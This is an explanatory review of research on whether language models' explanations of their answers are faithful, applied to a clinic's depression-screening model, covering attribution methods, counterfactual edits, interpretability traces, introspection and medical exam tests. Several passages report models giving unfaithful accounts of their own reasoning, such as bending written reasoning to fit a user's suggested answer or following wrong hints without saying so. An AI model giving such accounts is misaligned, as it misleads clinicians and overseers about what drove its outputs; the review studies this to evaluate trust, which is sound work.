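A clinic's explanations are for people, who may gain much less from them than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested both people and language models on yes-or-no general knowledge questions. The 28 human participants, all students, saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, with and without its explanation.

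Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, a gain that may be due to chance. Their average confidence still rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, which is worrying for a screening service.

The participants did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. When the explanation didn't address what had changed, they often had to guess, and a persuasive detail could turn a correct guess into a wrong one. In one case, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred how GPT-4 would judge police officers.

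Language models seemed to gain far more: GPT-3.5 improved by about 30 points on average and GPT-4.1 by about 15. But they could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. On one set of questions, GPT-4's explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36% to 66%, mainly because GPT-3.5 guessed on 77% of questions instead of 44%. When it guessed, its accuracy rose only from 81% to 85%.

The language-model judge agreed with the human participants' predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Good results with automated predictors are therefore weak evidence of what clinicians would learn from the same explanations.

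### Highlighted words and highlighted sentences

Hong and Roth's later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compares highlights with written explanations. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table gives the change in the percentage of answers GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

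| Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Most important word or short phrase, by attribution | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Most important sentence, by attribution | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Attribution result rewritten as fluent prose | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Rationale written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Chain of thought | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Isolated words barely helped the predictor, perhaps because they had lost their context. Fluent rewriting didn't help much either, although it would probably make the result more pleasant to read. If the clinic wants its highlights to help staff anticipate the model, marking whole sentences is worth trying.

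The large gain from chains of thought is harder to interpret because much of it probably came from information about the passage. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. In one example, a model's reasoning included the fact that the passage did not mention the office that the follow-up question asked about, which gave away the answer.

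Chains of thought had no such advantage in the other two studies. In Hong and Roth's first experiment, chains of thought were about as useful as rationales that followed the answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the Qwen models' explanations helped more than their reasoning did, although the reasoning was about five times as long.

### Asking a model to change its own answer

The clinic could also have the model make the prediction by asking, "What would have to be different in this note for you to score it below 0.5?" The model writes a counterfactual version of the note, and the clinic submits it in a new conversation to check whether the score falls below 0.5.

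*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models this way, including GPT-4.1 and o3. One task was to predict heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The researchers first collected each model's answer for all 1,936 combinations of the values they allowed, so they knew which small changes would alter its answer.

They measured the distance between two patients by dividing the difference in each feature by its full range and averaging the results:

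distance = (1 / number of features) × Σ (difference in feature / range of feature)

Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 140 and cholesterol of 240, and the smallest edit that would change its answer is lowering his blood pressure to 120. Blood pressure ranges from 110 to 180, so the edit's distance, averaged over the four features, is (20 / 70) / 4 = 0.07. If the model instead proposes a 30-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 110 and cholesterol of 150, the distance is 0.66. This edit also changes the answer, but it is 0.59 larger than necessary and shows almost nothing about what mattered for this man.

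The models often overshot like this when the prompt asked only for a change that would reverse their answer. On heart disease, the edits reversed the answer 91% to 100% of the time. Those from o3 always did, but they overshot by an average of 0.50, half the greatest possible distance.

When the prompt asked for the smallest sufficient change, the edits changed the model's answer only 19% to 34% of the time. The successful edits were close to the decision boundary, but no model found the smallest possible edit for more than 19% of patients. A clinician who believed such an explanation would usually be wrong about what would change the model's answer.

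Random variation doesn't seem to explain the failures. In a test on income predictions, 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Mayne and colleagues also read 30 samples of reasoning from a version of DeepSeek-R1 and found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer. It wrote as if some other model would make the decision. Instructing it to predict its own answer raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

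These failures are compatible with the positive results from the prediction tests. A model's explanation may correctly identify high blood pressure as a factor that makes it more likely to predict heart disease, even if the model cannot give the value at which its answer changes. Predictors comparing broad categories, such as normal and high blood pressure, need only the first kind of information.

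### Edits to ordinary text

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* reports better results on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The 12-point rise with each doubling of model size adds up to a large difference. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model changed its own answer in about 4% of cases, averaged over three prompts, while the largest did so in 89%.

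Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship with general ability, but the smallest model they tested had 27 billion parameters. In the newer study, most of the improvement occurred below that size, and Qwen 2.5 32B and 72B had almost the same success rates with the plain prompt.

The tasks also differ. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes little of a review's text but moves it well past the point where the answer changes, so an edit that looks minimal may not be close to that point. Success with such an obvious word is weak evidence of self-knowledge, as with the phrases deleted in ARBITER's test. An edit can also change the answer without addressing every cause of it. For example, the clinic's model might lower its score by rewriting the sentences about sleep and choir while leaving the referral unchanged.

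### Naming the key words first

The most relevant result for highlights comes from changing the order of the request. The study used three prompts: a plain one, one in the same conversation as the original answer, and one that asked the model to list the words behind its answer and then change only those words. The averages below cover ten models on both tasks.

| Prompt | Edits that changed the answer | Edits within evidence marked by people |
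|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62% | 40% |
| Same conversation | 65% | 43% |
| Key words first | 63% | 46% |

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found that the edits models made after naming the key words matched human judgements best. It also concluded that these edits were less faithful, but that depends on which edits they are compared with. On average, they succeeded less often than edits written in the same conversation, but slightly more often than edits from the plain prompt.

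The drop in success rates is clearest in the Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters, which did worse on both tasks than with the plain prompt. On film reviews, the largest model's rate fell from 94% to 83%, while the share of its edits within human evidence rose from 54% to 60%. The listed words may have been the ones people would expect rather than the ones that mattered most to the model. But these edits also changed less of the text, which could explain some of the failures even if the list was right.

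A supplier could therefore make its highlights agree better with clinicians' choices by rewording the prompt, without making them more faithful. The clinic can check this by requesting edits with and without the list of key words and comparing how often each kind changes the score.

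## Comparing explanations with the model's internal computation

The tests so far have changed the input or the question and then checked what the model wrote. Anyone who has the model's files can also trace the numerical calculation that produces its answer, or alter that calculation partway through. If the clinic could learn from the calculation what produced the depression score, it could compare the rationale directly with what it found.

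### How attribution methods score words

Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each token's numerical representation. This can mislead when the score has levelled off. If a note contains overwhelming evidence of depression, a tiny change to any one phrase barely moves the score, so every phrase looks unimportant. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids this by moving in small steps from an empty baseline x′ to the real input x and averaging the gradient along the way:

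score = (x − x′) × average of ∂F/∂x between x′ and x

F is the model's output. The method applies the formula to each number in a token's representation and adds up the results to get the token's score. The scores of all the tokens sum to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. The scores depend on which baseline the tester chooses, and the points between the baseline and the real input don't correspond to any actual text.

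Perturbation methods measure how a model's output changes when words are removed. LIME fits a regression to the outputs for these altered texts, giving more weight to texts closer to the original, and uses each word's coefficient as its score. Huang and colleagues compared LIME's scores with ChatGPT's own.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added to an empty text:

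φ(j) = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [val(S with j) − val(S)]

Here N is the number of words, S runs over every set of words that excludes j, and val is the model's output for that set. The clinic can calculate Shapley values by hand if it treats the three highlights as one item, "symptoms", and the referral as another. The score was 0.82 with both, 0.74 with only the referral, 0.45 with only the symptoms and 0.20 with neither. Adding the symptoms first raises the score by 0.25, and adding them second raises it by 0.08, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.165. The referral's is 0.455, and the two sum to 0.62, the difference between 0.82 and 0.20. Other methods can give different values, and simple deletion gives the symptoms only 0.08.

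Attention weights are part of the model's own calculation. In each layer, the model compares a "query" vector for the current token with a "key" vector for each token it can draw on, and converts the results into weights that sum to 1. It then mixes the tokens' "value" vectors in those proportions. Atakishiyev and colleagues give the formula:

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a query, and softmax produces the weights. A high weight means the model took a lot of information from that token's position, so the weights can look like a ready-made explanation.

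### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights show the reason for a model's prediction. They used recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The attention weights correlated only weakly with gradient scores and with the effects of deleting words. For many texts, they also found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, which made it hard to claim that the original weights showed the reason for it.

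Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this test changed the attention weights for one text at a time and kept the rest of the network fixed, although the network had learned the two together. They instead trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. These weights were less useful than the originals when a simpler model had to rely on them. On some datasets, giving every word equal weight worked about as well as learned attention, so those datasets were of little use for testing whether attention explains predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't refute the first.

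The dispute was less conclusive than the two papers' titles suggest. A high attention weight is not enough to show that a word drove a prediction, but finding alternative weights that give the same prediction doesn't prove that the word had no influence. Researchers need to test this separately for each model and task. Attention is also harder to interpret in current language models because they have many layers of it. By the later layers, the vector at the word "choir" contains information from other parts of the note, so a high weight there may have little to do with the word itself.

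### Comparing inputs to the answer and the explanation

Attribution methods can also show which parts of the input influenced the wording of an explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, calculate SHAP scores for the answer and for each token of the explanation. They divide each set of scores by the sum of its absolute values, then average the explanation's sets across its tokens. Their measure, CC-SHAP, is the cosine similarity between this average and the answer's scores. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is 1 if the model used the input in the same proportions for the answer and the explanation.

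In the clinic's example, the symptoms contribute 27% to the answer and the referral contributes 73%. If they contribute 80% and 20% to the rationale, CC-SHAP is 0.56.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 older models on 100 examples from each of five tasks, scoring how similarly each model used the input when it answered and when it explained its answer. On three of the tasks, explanations written after the answer had average scores between −0.19 and 0.25, so the models used the input quite differently for the two. Models with chat training mostly scored higher than the versions without it, and model size made no clear difference.

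CC-SHAP could still miss the omission that matters most to the clinic. If the referral steers the rationale towards sleep, it contributes heavily to the rationale's wording, so CC-SHAP is high even though the rationale never mentions the referral.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and the earlier tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's answers and explanations fit together, rather than faithfulness. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it, because the model could produce the answer and the explanation through separate internal pathways. They also found that different tests gave very different results for the same model. When GPT-2 compared pairs of sentences, its written reasoning passed two tests 100% of the time and three others 0%. GPT-2's answers rarely change after edits, and some tests count an unchanged answer as a pass while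 others count it as a failure.

Whether their argument matters depends on the kind of claim being made. "The score is high because she sleeps badly" is a claim about which evidence mattered, and the clinic can test it by changing the phrases about sleep, without looking inside the network. Testing a claim about the steps the model took, such as "I weighed her poor sleep against her normal appetite", requires evidence from inside the network.

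### Attribution on clinical notes

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained ModernBERT, a small language model, to predict whether a patient's hospital stay was longer than the median. Their data were 467 discharge summaries from patients with kidney stones. For 20 summaries, they deleted LIME's ten highest-scoring tokens one at a time. The model's confidence usually fell sharply after the first one or two deletions and changed little after three or four. Deleting random tokens had a weaker, more gradual effect.

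The experiment therefore supports the top few highlights but not the rest. A screen that marks ten words in the same yellow would give a clinician the wrong impression that the last six matter as much as the first four. Overlapping evidence may also explain part of the plateau.

The most frequent words on LIME's lists included underscores, numbers, "and", "Your" and "no". Miok and colleagues treated these as uninformative and filtered them out, which left medical terms such as "blood" and "ureteral". The filtered list looks more plausible, but it could be less faithful if the model relied on "no" or on a formatting mark.

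In another demonstration, they masked random words in an invented note about a woman with chest pain. The model gave 86 of the 500 masked versions a predicted probability of a long stay above 0.75, even though some were almost meaningless. They don't report the probability for the intact note, so it is hard to tell how surprising this is. The model was also trained on data from kidney-stone patients, not people with chest pain. Still, LIME fits its regression to this kind of text. Miok and colleagues also warn that LIME's random sampling can produce different highlights each time, but they did not measure how often this happens.

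Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) developed *EpiScreen*, a set of language models trained to distinguish epilepsy from psychogenic seizures, which look similar but need different treatment. They used integrated gradients to score whole sentences. Models trained on notes from one hospital system and tested on notes from another had AUCs of up to 0.875 and 0.980.

The evidence that the highlighted sentences drove the model's predictions is much weaker. In one patient's note, the top sentence, which described left-sided movements lasting 45 minutes, scored 0.946. The tenth, which mentioned a childhood fall from a horse, scored 0.783. The ten scores add up to about 8.7, so they cannot be shares of a change in probability, which can be at most 1. Zhou and colleagues argue that the highlights match neurologists' reasoning, but that is evidence that the highlights are plausible, not that the model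 relied on them. They report no test in which they deleted the sentences and ran the model again.

The EpiScreen study tested whether the system helped neurologists with 300 cases. Accuracy rose from 79.3% to 88.0% for a pair of residents and from 81.7% to 89.3% for a pair of senior neurologists. But the neurologists saw the predicted diagnosis and the highlighted sentences together, and no group saw the diagnosis alone, so it is unclear whether the highlights contributed to the gain or the prediction accounted for all of it.

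### When the stated method differs from the traced one

Attribution scores relate inputs to outputs but reveal little about the steps in between. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace those steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the model. Its components, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For each prompt, they mapped which features activated which others, then checked the map by suppressing or boosting some features in the original model.

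In one case, the model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, while another worked out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The part about the ones is close to what the second pathway did, but the rest describes the method taught at school. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned a different way to do it from training on sums.

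Another case involved written reasoning. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it can't calculate directly, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The trace showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. When the user suggested a different answer, the written reasoning changed to match it. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the trace matched the written steps, and a wrong suggestion did not change the final answer.

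The case closest to screening was a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with abdominal pain, headache and high blood pressure. When asked which other symptom to check, the model suggested visual disturbances and said that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The trace contained features for preeclampsia, although the prompt never used the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem, so the stated diagnosis did influence the answer. In the trace, pregnancy contributed most to the diagnosis, followed by blood pressure, but the model's short rationale did not give this ranking.

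Traces like these are hard to get. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successful cases. Their method also doesn't show why the model attended to one part of the prompt rather than another. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding a trace takes a few hours of human work, even for prompts of tens of words. The clinic's note has 35 words, but a discharge summary can have more than a thousand.

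### Can a model report its own internal state?

The addition example shows that a model can lack access to its own method, as Herrewijnen and colleagues would expect, but not that models always lack it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested for such access by changing a model's activations and asking whether it noticed. To get a pattern for "all caps", for example, Lindsey recorded the activations for text in capitals and subtracted those for a control prompt, then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation.

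Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the added concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. None of the models in regular use reported an added concept during 100 trials without one. Even when they succeeded, the models may have invented other details in their reports, such as how intense the thought felt.

Another experiment comes closer to testing how a model explains its answer. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, and the model said it was an accident. When Lindsey also added the "bread" pattern to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text, which is some evidence against the view that models explain their answers from the text alone.

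Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent responses but named the right concept in only 13.9%. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify it. Part of the detection rate may also come from a tendency to say yes. At one setting, the altered Qwen model said it felt as though it had hands 29% of the time, though it reported injections more often.

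Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that this ability came mainly from the later training that turns a model into an assistant, not from the initial training on text. But noticing an anomaly wouldn't help much with the clinic's problem. A faithful rationale has to name the referral, which is an ordinary part of the note, so the model may not detect anything unusual about it.

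Models' reports about themselves can also change for irrelevant reasons. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible data-entry task. With every action, each model rated its distress from 1 to 7. One available tool was described as resetting the model's "internal processing state" but did not help with the task. After models used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect on every model, and none on Claude. Telling the models to ignore such language did not remove the effect in Gemini or Grok.

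Szeider notes that the wording may have changed the models' internal states, so the reports could be accurate, like a patient's report of less pain after a placebo. Either way, the ratings were a poor guide to progress on the task. The experiment did not test reasons for a prediction, but a clinic could adapt it for a model that reports its confidence. The clinic could add "Calibration complete" to the prompt and check whether the stated confidence rises while the accuracy stays the same.

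### Internal evidence as ground truth

Checking a verbal explanation against a model's activations requires matching the explanation's words to patterns in the network. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) does this for classifiers by averaging a model's activations on texts that contain a concept and subtracting the average for texts that don't. It then removes increasing amounts of the resulting pattern while the model classifies a text, and counts the concept as influential if the probability of the answer changes reliably. An explanation's faithfulness score is the share of its cited concepts that pass this test.

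For four open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the average score ranged from 32% to 96%. Gemma 2 9B scored 96% when it classified news articles correctly but 56% on legal texts. The study also included wrong answers, which many deletion studies leave out. On legal texts, Gemma 2 27B scored 53% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong, but not every model scored lower on wrong answers.

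The score measures only soundness, because the method never tests concepts that the explanation leaves out. The patterns may also mix concepts. If most students referred by the counselling service sleep badly, a pattern for "referral" will probably include some of the pattern for "poor sleep", so removing the "referral" pattern could lower the score because of either concept.

Failing to find a concept is even harder to interpret. In a second task, the models answered questions such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. Bhan and colleagues searched the models' activations for the intermediate step, in this case Ingmar Bergman. Even when the models answered correctly, the method found the right intermediate step only 48% to 65% of the time. In the other cases, the models may have answered without using that step, or the method may have missed it.

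Internal evidence therefore can't yet serve as ground truth for written explanations. It covers only part of the computation, and people or other models have to interpret each pattern. It is most convincing when it contradicts a specific claim and an intervention in the original model confirms the contradiction. The clinic would do better to test whether the referral raised the depression score by editing the referral, which takes less work and doesn't require access to the model's files.

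Examining the model's activations could show whether it assumes that referred students sleep badly even when the note doesn't mention sleep, which deletion alone didn't settle. With an open model, the clinic could delete the sleep phrases and check whether the "poor sleep" pattern still appears in the activations. If it does, and removing the pattern lowers the score, the model probably inferred poor sleep from the rest of the note.

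## Tests on medical cases

The weights of the best-known commercial models aren't public, so outsiders can test these models' medical explanations only through inputs and outputs. Two studies from 2026 did this with exam questions, and both found that removing evidence a model had cited usually left its answer unchanged. The researchers took this as a sign that the explanations were unfaithful. But an answer can stay the same for other reasons, and the published results are detailed enough to check some of them.

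### Redacting quotations

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about medical cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models reasoned in up to five steps and supported each step with a word-for-word quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again.

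The answer changed after only 10% to 12% of redactions. In one question, a six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and white blood cells with large bubbles full of microbes. Redacting "recurrent bacterial infections" doesn't remove the fact, because the next sentence mentions several hospital stays for bacterial infections. An unchanged answer is therefore no evidence that the model ignored the infections.

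Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that single redactions can understate influence. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) make a similar point in their review, *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

Redactions caused a net loss of right answers for all three models, although the study also reports that they improved predictions more often than they harmed them. For ChatGPT-5, they corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones. But ChatGPT-5 had 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so redaction corrected the equivalent of 2.5 answers and spoiled 4.6, and accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. The same calculation gives a larger net loss for the other two models. (The main text gives Claude's drop as one percentage point, but the appendix gives it as eight, which fits its other results.) Wrong answers are also more likely to change for any reason, since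 models tend to be less sure of them.

A second experiment incidentally shows how easily answers can change when the evidence stays the same. Before each question, the models saw three solved examples in which the right answer was always option B. Gemini's accuracy then rose from 87% to 97% on questions where the right answer was not B, and fell to 80% where it was. The opposite would be expected if the model had learned to favour B.

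At least ten of Gemini's 100 answers must have changed in the first case, about as many as a typical redaction changed. Gemini may even have avoided B after seeing it three times in a row, but none of its explanations mentioned this. The pattern changed Claude's and ChatGPT-5's accuracy by at most four points, so their explanations probably didn't need to mention it.

In the third experiment, the prompt ended with a hint that claimed to give the correct answer but was sometimes wrong. When the hint was wrong, Claude chose its answer in 80% of cases, ChatGPT-5 in 74% and Gemini in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint 51% of the time, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. Claude followed the hint equally often whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. Still, a clinician who reads that an answer came from a hint can discount that answer, which is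 much harder when the explanation gives only medical reasons.

These rates may be too low, because the researchers searched for phrases containing "hint" or "hinted" and would have missed other wording. They also searched explanations of two to four sentences, and Young found that hints are mentioned much less often in final answers than in hidden reasoning. The closest clinical equivalent to such a hint would be a GP's letter that says "this is depression", which is far more explicit than a referral route.

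### Removing concepts

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, removed medical concepts instead of exact quotations. Six models, two of them specialised in medicine, answered 150 MedQA questions and listed the concepts behind each answer. The researchers removed the explicit mention of one concept at a time, asked again and calculated

causal faithfulness score = cited concepts whose removal changed the answer / all cited concepts

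Only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for wrong ones. Scores were also lower on questions that a model answered more consistently over ten runs (a rank correlation of −0.466). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify those answers afterwards.

The study also advises particular caution about explanations based on symptoms, since only 19.2% of cited symptoms changed the answer, compared with 31.8% of anatomical concepts. That would matter for depression screening, but the evidence is weak because the study classed only 156 cited concepts as symptoms, out of roughly 4,500 if each answer cited five. With so few, the difference between 19.2% and the overall rate of 23.3% could easily be due to chance.

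Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks which further finding is most likely. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that can affect the heart, palate and parathyroid glands. It cited five concepts:

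| Cited concept | Answer after removal |
|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | Unchanged |
| Heart defects | Changed |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed |

The score is 3/5 = 0.60, and Bolla and colleagues describe the two concepts that made no difference as post-hoc rationalisations. But the model could have used both the heart defect and the facial features, because the heart defect still points to DiGeorge syndrome when the facial features are missing.

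The mother's lithium use is a different kind of clue, probably included to tempt people into choosing one of the wrong options, an elongated tricuspid valve. *Lithium Use in Pregnancy and the Risk of Cardiac Malformations* links lithium in early pregnancy to heart malformations, including Ebstein's anomaly, which affects the tricuspid valve. Removing a false lead shouldn't change a correct answer, even if the model considered the lead and rejected it.

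The results for the last two concepts, "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", are harder to explain because neither term appears in the case as printed. If there was nothing to remove, the new answers came from random variation. If the removal affected the option "Low PTH" (parathyroid hormone), the model could no longer choose its original answer. In either case, the results don't show that the model relied on the diagnosis it cited.

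In another test, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer to this question after one of three rewordings meant to preserve every clinical detail.

### Easy questions and unstable answers

Exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020), which introduced MedQA, gives an example question about a newborn who becomes jittery and begins to shake an hour after birth. The question mentions the mother's diabetes, her insulin treatment, a very high HbA1c, high glucose readings and the baby's large size. All point to low blood sugar in the baby, so removing any one of them should not change the answer.

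Suppose each clue adds one point towards a diagnosis, and a model chooses that diagnosis when the total is at least three. On an easy question with five clues, removing any one leaves four points, so the answer stays the same and the causal faithfulness score is 0. On a hard question with three clues, removing any one changes the answer, so the score is 1. The model uses every clue in both questions, so an explanation that lists them all is equally faithful in both.

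Redundant clues could explain why correct answers had lower scores. Bolla and colleagues defined easy questions as those that the models mostly got right, and MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0.035 on easy questions but 0.382 on hard ones. They acknowledge that redundant clues can remain after a concept is removed, but they never remove several concepts together. Another check would be to replace a fact with its opposite. Matton and colleagues did this in their medical test, for example by changing an abnormal laboratory result to a normal one.

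Random variation has the opposite effect, making irrelevant concepts look influential. The ten runs of each question show roughly how large this effect might be. If a model gives its most common answer in a share *a* of runs, two runs will disagree at least 1 − *a* of the time and at most twice that. The table compares this range with the changes after a concept was removed.

| Model | Runs giving the most common answer | Expected change from a rerun | Change after removing a concept |
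|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 96% | 4–8% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 8–16% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 92% | 8–16% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | 9–18% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 17–34% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM | 73% | 27–54% | 28% |

Random variation could account for all the changes in the last three models, but removing concepts probably did matter for the first three. This calculation assumes that the removal test used the same randomness setting as the ten runs. *Beyond Accuracy*, a companion study by the same researchers (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), suggests that it did, since its medical models ran at that setting without fixed random seeds.

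Variation in the model's answers could also produce the link between inconsistency and higher scores. If the answer to a question often changes from run to run, it will also change often after words are removed, even if those words had no effect. The researchers had the repeated runs needed to correct for this, but they report no correction. They also report no comparison with removing irrelevant text, and no separate result for concepts that were absent from the question.

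*Beyond Accuracy* provides a rough substitute for the comparison with irrelevant text. When the researchers added a phrase about the patient's age, race and sex to questions for the same six models, 20.3% of the answers changed, nearly as many as the 23.3% that changed when a cited concept was removed. However, the added phrase sometimes contradicted the case, such as by describing a 25-year-old woman as a 45-year-old White man, so some of those changes may have been reasonable responses to a confusing question.

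The 23.3% is therefore not the proportion of faithful citations. Redundant clues lower it, random changes in the model's answers raise it, and both effects vary between questions. Models are also hard to compare by this score, because one with unstable answers can look more faithful than one with stable answers.

Bolla and colleagues also warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. The warning is sensible, but the low overlap doesn't show that the models reasoned differently. Even between runs of the same model, cited concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14%, although the full explanations were usually similar in meaning. The overlap may be low because the measure counts "heart defects" and "cardiac anomalies" as different concepts.

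### Asking what would change the diagnosis

The companion study also asked the models to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a specified wrong option correct. In one success, MedGemma changed a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which raised the correct dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In one failure, GPT-4o-mini changed the sex of a patient with inflamed bowels from male to female, but its answer stayed the same.

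Only 25.3% of the 900 attempts succeeded, and the most common failure was an edit that didn't move the answer to the requested option. MedGemma succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 in 10.0%, although the latter had the highest causal faithfulness score, so the two tests measure different things. The editing test is also harder than asking what would change an answer, because the model must reach one particular alternative, and another language model judged whether each edit was plausible.

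### A combined score

Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, combine plausibility (*P*) and faithfulness (*F*) into a single trustworthiness score. They start with the average and subtract a penalty when the two differ:

score = (P + F) / 2 − (P − F)² / [2(P + F)] = 2PF / (P + F)

The combined score is the harmonic mean of plausibility and faithfulness, which stays low if either number is low. On questions about pain treatment, Gemma 7B had a plausibility of 0.79 and a faithfulness of 0.23, so its combined score was 0.36. A simple average would have been 0.51.

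The penalty works as intended, but the formula treats plausibility and faithfulness as interchangeable. A plausibility of 0.9 and a faithfulness of 0.5 give a combined score of 0.64, and swapping the two values gives the same result. A clinic that wants to know what drove a prediction would need the two scores separately.

The faithfulness score has three parts. The first measures whether questions written from an explanation can be answered using that same explanation. The second measures whether the model changes its answer when it reads an argument for the opposite one, which may only show that the model is easy to persuade. The third is based on Madsen and colleagues' redaction test, in which a model should answer "unknown" once the words it listed as important are removed. But Meditron, a medical model, did comparatively well on this part for the pain questions because it tended to answer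 "Unknown" by default.

### Evidence that arrives late

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, studied how models rate urgency as evidence arrives during an emergency triage interview. In triage, a nurse rates each patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read 425 simulated interviews and 50 written by clinicians. The models rated the patient after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the main reason for the visit), and at four later points.

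The researchers measured agreement with the correct ratings using a weighted kappa, which counts large errors more than small ones. On the simulated interviews, the models scored 0.32 to 0.47 after the chief complaint and 0.33 to 0.46 at the end. The rest of the interview contained useful information but didn't help the models. Three clinicians rated 50 of these interviews and could choose how long to wait before giving each rating. They tended to wait longer than the models and scored 0.89 to 0.94, compared with 0.30 for the best model.

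Removing the chief complaint lowered the models' agreement by 0.03 to 0.21 at the first point, but by only 0.01 to 0.09 at the end of the interview. The final drop was clearly more than chance for three of the six models. Removing stretches of the later conversation changed the final agreement by at most about 0.02. Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint.

The models may still have used the rest of the interview. The tests measured agreement with the correct ratings, which can stay the same while individual ratings move in both directions, and none of the removals covered the second half of the later turns. In the four open models, the later turns lowered the probability of the correct rating, typically to between a half and a sixth of its earlier value.

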